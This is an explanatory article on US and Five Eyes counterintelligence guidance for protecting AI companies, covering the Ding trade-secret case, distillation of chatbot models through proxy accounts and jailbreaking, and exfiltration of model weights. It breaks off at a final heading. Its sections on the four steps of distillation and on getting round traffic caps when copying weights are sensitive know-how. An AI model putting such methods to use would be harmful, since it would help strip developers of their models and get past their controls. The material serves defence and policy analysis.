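# US counterintelligence warnings on protecting AI technology: the NCSC and Five Eyes guidance

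## What the warnings say and who issued them

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) plans and coordinates the US government's work against foreign spies. In October 2021 it warned American companies and researchers that foreign states, above all China, were trying to obtain their artificial intelligence (AI) and four other technologies. Two years later the security services of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, agreed on five principles for protecting technology companies. In October 2024 the NCSC published the American edition of Secure Innovation, longer guidance developed from those principles. British and American officials have issued further warnings since, most recently in the autumn of 2026.

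Counterintelligence means finding and stopping spying by foreign states and those who work for them. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make an AI model work, so anyone who copies them can run the model. Distillation is training one model on the answers of another, which can copy abilities without copying weights. The best-known allegation of distillation is that the Chinese company DeepSeek used data from OpenAI's ChatGPT to train its R1 model, as SiliconANGLE recounted in *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who takes or leaks what they can reach. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Critical assets are the few things whose theft would harm a company most; in 2021 the NCSC called them "crown jewels".

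### An office that can warn but not order

Congress created a National Counterintelligence Executive in 2002. The NCSC took over that role in 2014, when the government combined its national counterintelligence and security work in one center, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)*. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, which covers war and national defense, places the center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose head oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies. The President appoints the NCSC's director with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code, the director heads counterintelligence for the whole government, subject to the Director of National Intelligence. George "Wes" Street held the post in September 2026.

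The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) mostly does planning. It ranks the foreign intelligence threats to the country, drafts a national counterintelligence strategy that it must revise at least every three years, and coordinates the counterintelligence budgets of the Pentagon, the FBI and the CIA. One clause in its list of duties also directs it to carry out counterintelligence outreach to the private sector and to coordinate public warnings about intelligence threats. Congress did not mention universities in that clause, but they are presumably part of the public, and the NCSC counts academia among the groups it works with.

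In December 2023 Congress rewrote a related duty of the NCSC. Until then the NCSC had to carry out and coordinate surveys of how vulnerable the government and the private sector were to foreign intelligence. Now it develops standards and criteria for such surveys, and others carry them out. The new wording also adds a mention of critical technologies.

The NCSC cannot compel companies to follow guidance such as Secure Innovation. The section of law that establishes the center gives it no power to inspect companies, demand their records or fine them. Congress also barred it from carrying out its own counterintelligence investigations or operations, at least in the text as amended to December 2024. Other agencies, chiefly the FBI, do the investigating. A company with a suspected spy on its staff could easily misread the NCSC's current mission statement as an offer to investigate, because it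 includes the word "investigate" in a list of work that the center leads across the government.

### The fact sheet of October 2021

The NCSC launched a campaign to warn companies and researchers with a fact sheet dated 22 October 2021, *Protecting Critical and Emerging U.S. Technologies from Foreign Threats*. It deliberately narrowed its focus to five sectors: AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, semiconductors and autonomous systems. It chose the sectors "where the stakes are potentially greatest for US economic and national security", as quoted in the South China Morning Post.

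The fact sheet's reasons for concern varied widely by sector, according to the Axios summary *Officials warn 5 key tech sectors will determine whether China overtakes U.S.* (2021). In biotechnology, foreign countries had already taken American technology and intellectual property, and governments might use genomics for surveillance and repression. In quantum computing, some foreign countries were spending substantially more than the United States and could therefore hire away its scientists, and the winner might be able to break into other countries' communications. In semiconductors, the United States relied on a single Taiwanese company for key chip components, and an adversary could exploit that chokepoint. Autonomous systems were on the list because each new one gives hackers another target. The fact sheet is therefore only partly about spying, and much of it concerns economic competition,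 in which spying is one way to catch up.

The warnings focus mainly on China, which the NCSC described as the main strategic competitor of the United States, with a well-funded plan for acquiring technology by legal and illegal means. The NCSC said Russia uses similar means with fewer resources. Officials warned that both governments use scientific collaboration and talent recruitment as well as espionage. This makes the warning hard for a company to act on, because most joint research projects and job offers are legitimate.

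The passage on AI forecast that, on current trends, China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that this would make cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns considerably worse. It also described two dangers. The first was the loss of American AI talent, intellectual property and research to foreign states that were seeking them. The second was interference with data. A model learns from examples, so an adversary who corrupts them can spoil what it learns, and one who controls data that a developer needs can withhold it. A company could be harmed this way even if no files were stolen, so it has reason to consider where its training data comes from as well as who might copy it.

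The fact sheet includes very little of the evidence behind its warning. Its endnotes cite public reports, chiefly the intelligence agencies' 2021 Annual Threat Assessment and the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress. The line about might, talent and ambition comes from the commission. The NCSC gave no case of a foreign state stealing AI from an American company and no figure for how often this happens or what it costs. Intelligence officials may well have known of cases they could not publish, but readers outside government had to take the word of the NCSC and the earlier reports that AI companies were under threat. The fact sheet is therefore better read as a statement of official concern than as proof.

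The NCSC asked for little. The South China Morning Post presented the fact sheet as a warning to American firms against working with China in the five sectors. Michael Orlando, then the NCSC's acting director, was more careful, telling reporters on the day of its release that he was not calling for the American and Chinese economies to separate: "If you are going to do business and collaborate, be smart about it." The fact sheet gave little guidance on how to do that, and the fuller advice came from the Five Eyes.

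### The summit of 2023 and the five principles

In mid-October 2023 the heads of the five countries' domestic security services met technology executives in Silicon Valley. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, hosted the event with former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The other four heads were Mike Burgess of Australia, David Vigneault of Canada, Andrew Hampton of New Zealand and Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5. *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023), from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), says this was the first time the five had appeared together in public and that the purpose was to brief executives on states that wanted their ideas and intellectual property.

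The leading American figure was thus the head of the FBI, not the head of the NCSC. The law may partly explain this, since Congress barred the NCSC from establishing its own contacts with foreign intelligence services. The FBI is also the closest American counterpart to MI5.

McCallum told the audience that all five countries were seeing a sharp rise in aggressive attempts by other states to steal a competitive advantage, and that the contest was most acute in technologies such as AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. His remarks appear in the announcement by Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organizations on security, NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*. Here too the rise came without a number. The services did, however, leave executives with five instructions, which NPSA set out at the launch and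 which New Zealand later put into plainer words in NZSIS's *Secure Innovation*. Taken together, the two versions come to this:

1. *Know the threats.* Learn how states and other hostile actors might try to get the company's technology, and where it is vulnerable to them.
2. *Secure your environment.* Make someone responsible for security risks, with a security lead at board level who has a say in the company's decisions.
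3. *Secure your products.* Build security in from the start, and actively manage and protect the company's intellectual property.
4. *Secure your partnerships.* Check that investors, suppliers and collaborators are who they claim to be and deserve the company's trust.
5. *Secure your growth.* Manage the risks of entering new markets and of hiring people into positions of trust.

None of this is specific to AI, and little of it was new. Hampton said the principles broadly matched advice New Zealand's agencies already gave, and he called adopting them a valuable first step. A founder could agree with every principle and still not know which files to lock up or who should not have access to them. The principles serve as headings, and the detail was to come in the guidance under them.

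Britain already had guidance with that detail. NPSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a computer-security body separate from the US agency with the same initials, had worked with technology companies to write it for start-ups and university spin-outs. They launched it alongside the principles in October 2023. They argued that a new company is most vulnerable when its founders have the least time to think about security, and that security measures cost less and work better if a company adopts them early.

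The other countries followed a year later, on 28 October 2024, when all five partners announced Secure Innovation as shared guidance. Each partner wrote its own edition from the same principles, so that a company with offices in London and San Francisco would get consistent advice in both. The NCSC put the American edition on its website. In ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024), Mike Casey, then the NCSC's director, presented the guidance as help for start-ups and for investors who want to protect the companies they back.

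The American announcement referred to nation-states without naming any. On the same day, in the British announcement, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024), McCallum gave China as his example of a sophisticated adversary working hard to steal from start-ups. By then, more than 500 British companies had used an online tool to draw up their own security plans. That is a respectable number for voluntary advice, but it does not show how many companies carried out their plans.

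### Later bulletins and the warnings of 2026

Between these larger publications, the NCSC issues short bulletins in a series called Safeguarding Our Future. Each describes one foreign intelligence threat and some steps against it, according to the NCSC's website. The bulletin most relevant to young AI companies concerns foreign investment in start-ups and dates from July 2024, three months before the American edition of Secure Innovation. Such investment is a risk because prospective investors can ask for information that a spy would otherwise have to steal. They expect to see a company's plans and technology and to meet its engineers, and a founder who is short of cash has a strong reason to agree.

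The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) covers suppliers in a separate leaflet, *Risks from Foreign Adversarial Exposure*. The leaflet cites several laws with more force than anything the NCSC can issue, including Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, which restricts federal agencies' and contractors' use of certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. An AI company that sells to the government may therefore already be required by its contracts to follow some of the leaflet's advice.

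The most pointed American warning about AI came from agencies other than the NCSC. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused China of distilling American models on a large scale, with tactics they called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In 2021 the NCSC had worried about talent, intellectual property and research, which a company can try to protect by restricting access. Distillation copies a model using only its answers, which a company supplies when it sells access to the model, so even perfect protection of the weights would not stop it.

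Two months earlier, former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The hearing treated AI labs as a target in their own right (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

McCallum returned to the subject on 13 October 2026, in his yearly speech on threats to Britain. *'Expect to be spied on'* (Koopman, 2026) quotes him telling technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors and sort your cybersecurity". This condenses the five principles but leaves out investors, partners and staff. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It will assess dangers that come from AI, such as terrorists using it to plan attacks, which is a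 separate job from protecting AI companies from spies. The Reuters summary of the speech, which ran as Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), likewise lists AI as a threat alongside Iran and Russia.

Three days later Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NCSC, gave American businesses much the same message. He told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and urged companies and government agencies to stay vigilant. President Trump had just put him in charge of a White House task force on AI, whose duties include reaching out to AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is based on an agreement in which technology leaders pledged to police the risks of AI. Trump called those pledges morally binding,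 which suggests that they, like the NCSC's advice, are not legally enforceable.

Unlike the NCSC in 2021, Clayton could cite a case. Prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, put a recording device in a conference room used by one of the company's executives. Clayton saw this as an effort to keep pace with or overtake the United States in AI. However, EconoTimes noted in *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026) that the charge concerns the interception of oral communications and that prosecutors have not charged the man with espionage.

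## Working out what to protect and from whom

Secure Innovation advises a company to first identify the assets most critical to its success, then work out who might want them and how they could get them. The NCSC's American edition is concerned with three groups: foreign states, competitors who want an advantage and criminals who want money. These groups overlap. A foreign government may encourage a competitor to steal, and the company it steals from usually cannot tell whether a government was involved.

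### Assets and routes

Model weights are the obvious first thing for an AI company to protect, since a thief needs only one copy and enough chips to run it. Training code and methods may be worth more in the long run, because weights soon go out of date and a rival with the methods could train the next model too. Some of the most useful knowledge isn't written down. An engineer who has spent three years on training runs knows which promising ideas failed, and can save a new employer the cost of testing them.

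Data includes the examples a model learns from and the records of what customers ask it. Chip and data-center designs matter mainly at companies that build their own, such as Google. The abilities that show in a model's answers also need protecting, because distillation copies them.

The NCSC lists seven routes by which hostile actors reach such assets: insiders, cyber intrusion, physical access, international travel, investment, overseas jurisdictions and the supply chain. Its 2021 fact sheet divided the matter differently, into ten methods that it ascribed to China:

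- intelligence services
- "non-traditional collectors", people whose main work is science or business but who also gather technology for the state
- talent recruitment programs
- front companies
- joint ventures
- mergers and acquisitions
- investment in science and technology
- research partnerships
- academic collaboration
- legal and regulatory demands on foreign companies

The seven routes are easier to plan around than these methods, because each route corresponds to something the company controls, such as a building, a contract or a hiring decision. A rough matching of assets to routes looks like this:

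| Asset | What a thief gains | Likely routes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished model | Cyber intrusion, insiders, a compromised cloud supplier |
| Training code and methods | The means to train the next model | Insiders, cyber intrusion, joint research |
| Data | Training material, customers' secrets | Suppliers who store or label it, offices in countries whose governments can demand it |
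| Chip and data-center designs | Cheaper and faster training | Insiders, manufacturers, physical access |
| What staff know | Years of trial and error | Recruitment, talent programs, travel, meetings with investors |
| Abilities visible in answers | A cheaper imitation of the model | Ordinary customer accounts |

The last row is missing from both of the NCSC's lists. Neither list shows how often thieves use each route, so a company has to look at actual cases to find out.

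### The Ding case

An insider committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Google hired Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, in 2019 to write software that helps its data centers run AI workloads on graphics chips (GPUs). His job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware and the software that controls it. Prosecutors describe what he did with that access in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). A jury has since found him guilty of the thefts, though the finer details remain the prosecutors' account.

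On 21 May 2022 Ding began copying material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network, but a newly made PDF presumably attracted less attention than a copy of the original file. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. They contained seven categories of trade secret, which covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its GPU systems, the software that runs both, and a custom network card, but did not include model weights.

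Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, was emailing Ding about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. An affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up program, agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7 percent stake. In November Ding sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

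Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during another trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

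Google restricted these documents to staff who worked on the subject, logged file transfers and compared badge scans with login locations. But Ding was one of those staff, and the logs could expose him only if someone checked them. A search of his history on 8 December, when he was already under suspicion, would probably have revealed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. His case also combined several of the routes the NCSC identifies. He was an insider who traveled to China and sought Chinese investors, so a company that checks each route separately could miss the pattern.

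After an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official calling this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the seven for theft stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The department's announcement is therefore out of date on the espionage convictions.

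The two charges differ in who benefits. Theft requires proof that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would suffer. Economic espionage requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Prosecutors pointed to an investor presentation that cited Chinese AI policy, and to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing power. Both date from the last two months of 2023, but the charged thefts had ended in April. The timing seems to have mattered, since Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the judge found no proof that Ding had the Chinese government in mind "during the relevant period". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins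 Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Ding's lawyers had gone further and told the jury that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the documents at all, for his start-up or for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge accepted that argument.

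On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000. The sentence was light, since each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four MiraclePlus entities under a law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

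The case is good evidence for the NCSC's warnings about insiders and fair evidence for those about foreign investment. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing directs such thefts because, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* pointed out, a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

### How a rival distills a model

Distillation needs no insider and no break-in. In outline, it works like this:

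1. The copier opens many accounts with the company whose model it wants to imitate, often through resellers that hide who the customer is.
2. It sends the model large numbers of questions on the skills it wants, such as coding or mathematics.
3. It records the answers and, where it can, the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step working that leads to each answer.
4. It discards poor answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest.

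Copying a model saves much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The complaint is about competitors who do it without permission.

As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data from OpenAI's models, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

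The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. Spread over a month, that would be about 22 a day, which an enthusiastic student could easily match. Some accounts probably sent far more than the average, but a copier can stay under a per-account limit by opening more accounts. The campaign can be detected only by comparing many accounts and noticing similar requests or a shared payment source.

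In a memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to an Associated Press report carried by WYSU (2026). The memo, quoted in Risky Business' *US Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaking, or prompts that get around a model's restrictions. A week earlier, according to ASIS International, a House committee had reported that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers even after American labs tightened their controls.

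### The advisory of September 2026

The most detailed accusation comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

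The agencies said Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

The agencies said the Chinese companies get access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The companies also send requests through cloud providers, aggregators that strip out user information, and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When one pathway closes, their software automatically switches to another.

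These claims remain accusations that no court has confirmed, and the advisory has at least one error in its dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The mistake may be only in the end date, and it does little to weaken the wider claim, which matches what Anthropic had reported independently about three of the six companies. Still, it is a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as established. The agencies also judged only that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

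The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. It has also said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Neither remark addresses the accounts and traffic the American companies described.

The agencies recommended three defenses:

- *Detect the pattern.* Watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their number.
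- *Spoil the product.* Subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less as training material.
- *Compare notes.* Share information among model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because each of them may see only a small part of a campaign.

Spoiling answers is the riskiest of these. If a company wrongly suspected a paying customer, that customer would get worse answers without warning, and the agencies reported that distillers test the quality of the answers they receive to spot countermeasures. Detection also has a drawback, because AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use, as Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

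These defenses can still achieve a good deal. In October, Anthropic announced new methods that, on early evidence, had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). For a campaign of 16 million exchanges, a cut of that size would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Even the smaller number is more than the 100,000 queries in an attack on Gemini that Google reported in February. Whether the remaining exchanges are enough to train a useful imitation depends on which answers get through.

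### Theft or a breach of contract

American officials and many commentators call unauthorized distillation theft. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributing part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to "theft via distillation". Contributors to the journal argued that the government already has the legal powers to respond and should use them in escalating steps. Anthropic, however, described the three companies' wrongdoing in contractual terms, citing its terms of service and regional restrictions.

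US trade secret law supports arguments both for and against treating distillation as theft. It treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening accounts under false identities looks like misrepresentation. But it permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, and distillation resembles that too. It is also unclear what the secret is, since the company sells the model's answers to anyone who pays. The argument for theft is strongest when distillers extract a chain of thought that the company hides, and weakest for a model like GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. The three agencies still included GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot AI's sources.

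How the copying is labeled matters less to a company deciding what to protect than it does to prosecutors. The company would have to enforce its rights against a business in China either way, so it is better off making the copying unprofitable in the first place.

### What Chinese law requires

Many American warnings about Chinese partners, investors and suppliers rest on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. The NCSC says in the American edition that the law lets Chinese intelligence agencies compel individuals and organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and does not allow those individuals and organizations to refuse. This is somewhat narrower than how people often summarize the law, as obliging every Chinese entity to share information with the state.

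Article 7 of the law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Neither article creates a standing duty to report whatever one learns abroad, so the popular summary overstates the law. Some specialists in Chinese law also read the duty to cooperate more narrowly than the NCSC does. They stress the words "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations.

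In practice, these limits probably offer little protection. A Chinese company that resisted a demand would have to rely on courts that answer to the Communist Party, and it would be defying a government that can damage it in many other ways. The NCSC's conclusion about what Chinese agencies can obtain is therefore reasonable, even if its account of the text is too categorical. The NCSC also warns that Russia's security service can force organizations to hand over data stored in Russia and forbid them to tell the data's owner.

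The law is therefore a good reason to keep critical data out of offices and data centers in China and to ask what a Chinese supplier or investor could hand over. But it is a poor basis for judging individual employees, because a legal power to demand help is not evidence that anyone has used it on a particular engineer. In Ding's case, prosecutors had years of records and still could not prove that he meant to help the Chinese state.

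## Putting the protective measures in place

The measures in Secure Innovation are ordinary, and a founder could read them in an hour. Carrying them out is harder because almost every one slows a young company down. The NCSC lets each company decide how to balance security against speed, and the American edition advises reducing risk "to a level you find acceptable". An invented start-up can illustrate this trade-off. It has 40 staff, and its one valuable product is a language model with 70 billion parameters.

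### A person in charge and a short list

The company first has to decide who is accountable for security. The five principles call for a board-level security lead, who at a company of 40 people will usually be a founder with another job already. The role takes a few hours a week, and founders have little time to spare, so they will be tempted to give the title to a junior engineer who knows network security. The arrangement has failed if the security lead hears about a new investor or supplier only after the contract is signed.

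The lead then lists the critical assets and works out the effect of losing each one. The list has to be short because, as NPSA admits in the British edition, a small company cannot protect everything against every threat. A list of 50 items means that nobody has set priorities. The hypothetical start-up might list only the weights, the training code and the records of customers' queries.

Founders also tend to think too narrowly about how theft could happen. "Everybody thinks about cyber," the NCSC's Mike Casey said in The Cipher Brief's *Memo to US Startups*, before turning to insiders. In one scenario in the NCSC's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024), a company rents space in a shared office, and a visitor takes papers about its manufacturing process from an unattended desk.

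### Limiting access

The NCSC's central advice is that companies put barriers around each critical asset and give access only to trusted people who need it. The scenarios booklet also recommends watching for large downloads, setting alerts for new or changed accounts, granting full administrator rights only when necessary, and regularly removing rights that people no longer need.

Limiting access means that engineers have to wait and researchers can no longer freely browse each other's work. The limits usually fail gradually, as people keep the access they were given for a project, until most of the company can copy the model. A simple check is to compare the list of people who left in the past year with the list of accounts that still work.

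The NCSC also recommends technical measures to stop insiders taking data out, without naming any. One such measure is a cap on outgoing traffic. The start-up stores each of its 70 billion parameters in 2 bytes, so the weights fill 140 gigabytes. Copying them out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes. Capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at 10 megabits per second would increase that to about 31 hours.

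Those 31 hours help only if someone is monitoring outgoing traffic. A thief who starts at six on Friday evening finishes at about one on Sunday morning. He could also shrink the weights first to half a byte per parameter, which makes many models only slightly worse. The file would then be 35 gigabytes and take under eight hours to send. Or he could send the full file at a tenth of the permitted speed, taking 13 days, in the hope that nobody notices. The start-up therefore needs an alert on the total volume each account sends out as well as a limit on speed. Neither measure stops someone who can plug a drive into the server, since 140 gigabytes fits on a cheap memory stick.

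The cap causes customers little trouble, because text answers are tiny compared with the model's weights. It becomes a problem when the company has a good reason to move the weights, for example to a new cloud provider. Somebody then has to lift the cap, and it would be sensible to require two people to approve this.

### Hiring and training

As a company grows, it can no longer rely on everyone knowing everyone, so the NCSC suggests checks on new staff covering identity, nationality and immigration status, employment and education, criminal and financial records, references and public sources. NPSA recommends matching the depth of the checks to the role and including temporary and contract workers. If six people at the start-up can access the weights, those six would get the more thorough checks. The checks slow hiring, and a good engineer may get another offer in the meantime.

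Even when a company screens people well, it can miss risks that develop later. NPSA calls screening a "snapshot", and Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying its files. Later signs matter more, but the NCSC's list of them is broad. It includes debt, unexplained wealth, conflicts at work and changes in work patterns, and nearly everyone at an AI start-up changes their work patterns before a launch. The NCSC sensibly recommends responding to such signs first with an offer of help.

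Training is cheaper, and the British edition includes a case that supports it. In 2020 criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malicious software at a factory, but the employee reported the approach and the plan failed. Staff will report such approaches only if doing so is easy and does not get them into trouble, so a company that never receives a report has reason to worry that its staff are staying silent.

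### The objection about ancestry

The NCSC does not explain what an employer should do once it knows an applicant's nationality. The American edition ends with a general note to consider existing laws, which limit what the employer can do. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer with 15 or more staff may not reject someone because of national origin. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, employers generally may not prefer citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

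Employers have lawful reasons to ask about citizenship or immigration status. They must confirm that each recruit may work in the United States, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the country. The export rule could justify applying for a license before filling a particular job. It does not justify treating a Chinese American engineer as more likely to steal technology.

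Critics fear that official warnings encourage employers to judge people by their national origin. In an April 2026 bulletin on "non-traditional collectors", ODNI acknowledged the contributions of foreign researchers and noted that collectors can be US citizens, but still urged particular awareness of "individuals from nations with goals that run counter to U.S. interests". By ODNI's definition, a collector needs no instructions, training or payment from a foreign intelligence service and may not know that he is one. An employer who applies this definition literally has little to screen for except national origin.

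In June 2026, John C. Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, argued in testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that suspicion based on ethnicity had "too often substituted for evidence-based enforcement" (Yang, *Testimony of John C. Yang*, quoted in The Tribune's *Alarm bell for us*). His main example was the China Initiative, a former Justice Department program that he said had pursued researchers over administrative errors. Yang wanted policy to rest on specific evidence of conduct, according to Small Wars Journal's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). The same article reports that Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, said 38 percent of the country's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. An AI company that screened by ancestry would therefore suspect more than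 a third of the researchers it most wants to hire, nearly all of whom are innocent.

Defenders of screening reply that it can be based on access and conduct instead. Tom Lyons, a co-founder of the nonprofit 2430 Group, told a congressional hearing in April that the country should vet students and other entrants more strictly without banning them, according to The Star's *US visa system 'rolls out red carpet' for Chinese spies* (2026). NPSA's role-based checks apply the same idea inside a company. Yang's position is close to this. When asked whether universities could address real infiltration without treating Chinese Americans as suspects, he said they could and recommended stronger disclosure of conflicts of interest (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*).

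Whether citizenship is itself a sign of risk remains disputed, because Beijing can put pressure on its citizens abroad. An engineer with parents in Shanghai may well face such pressure, but that is a reason to give the engineer a safe person to tell, and suspicion would make that conversation less likely. ODNI's first example also supports looking at conduct. An engineer who stole American missile-detection technology was a dual citizen of the United States and China, so he would have passed a check for US citizenship. He had moved thousands of files to personal devices, which a download alert might have caught. The start-up would do better to apply the same alerts, travel rules and declarations of outside work to everyone who can access the weights.

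### Partners and suppliers

The NCSC advises a company to settle why it wants a partnership, who the partner is and what it will share before it shares anything. The NCSC's *Due Diligence Guidance* (2024) explains how to identify the partner. The company starts with the partner and follows the chain of owners up to the "ultimate beneficial owner", the person who ultimately controls or profits from the partner. The company then asks which firms in the chain could influence it or see its technology.

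Much of this checking can be done with free sources such as company registries, sanctions lists, press releases and old versions of websites. Checking a partner with simple ownership might take an afternoon, but a chain of offshore companies may require a lawyer. The NCSC's warning signs vary in quality. Whether a partner's "values" align with the company's own is too vague to be much help. A contradiction between what the partner said and what the records show is much more useful, because the company can ask the partner about it and see how they respond.

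Suppliers need the same checks, because a careful company can still lose its secrets through another company's product. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and about 18,000 users downloaded it. The NCSC recommends contracts that set minimum security standards and require suppliers to report breaches and changes of ownership. A start-up of 40 people is unlikely to be able to dictate terms to a large cloud provider, but it can still choose which suppliers have access to its model weights. A firm that labels training data, for example, doesn't need that access.

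Start-ups also give information away in public. In September 2025 the NCSC and its Canadian partners warned about pitch competitions with links to the Chinese government, some of which require entrants to describe their patents and business strategy in detail. One organizer, the China Association for Science and Technology, says its 2024 competition received 2,032 projects from 50 countries. A founder can enter such a contest more safely by first filing for patents and deciding which questions to refuse.

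### A foreign fund makes an offer

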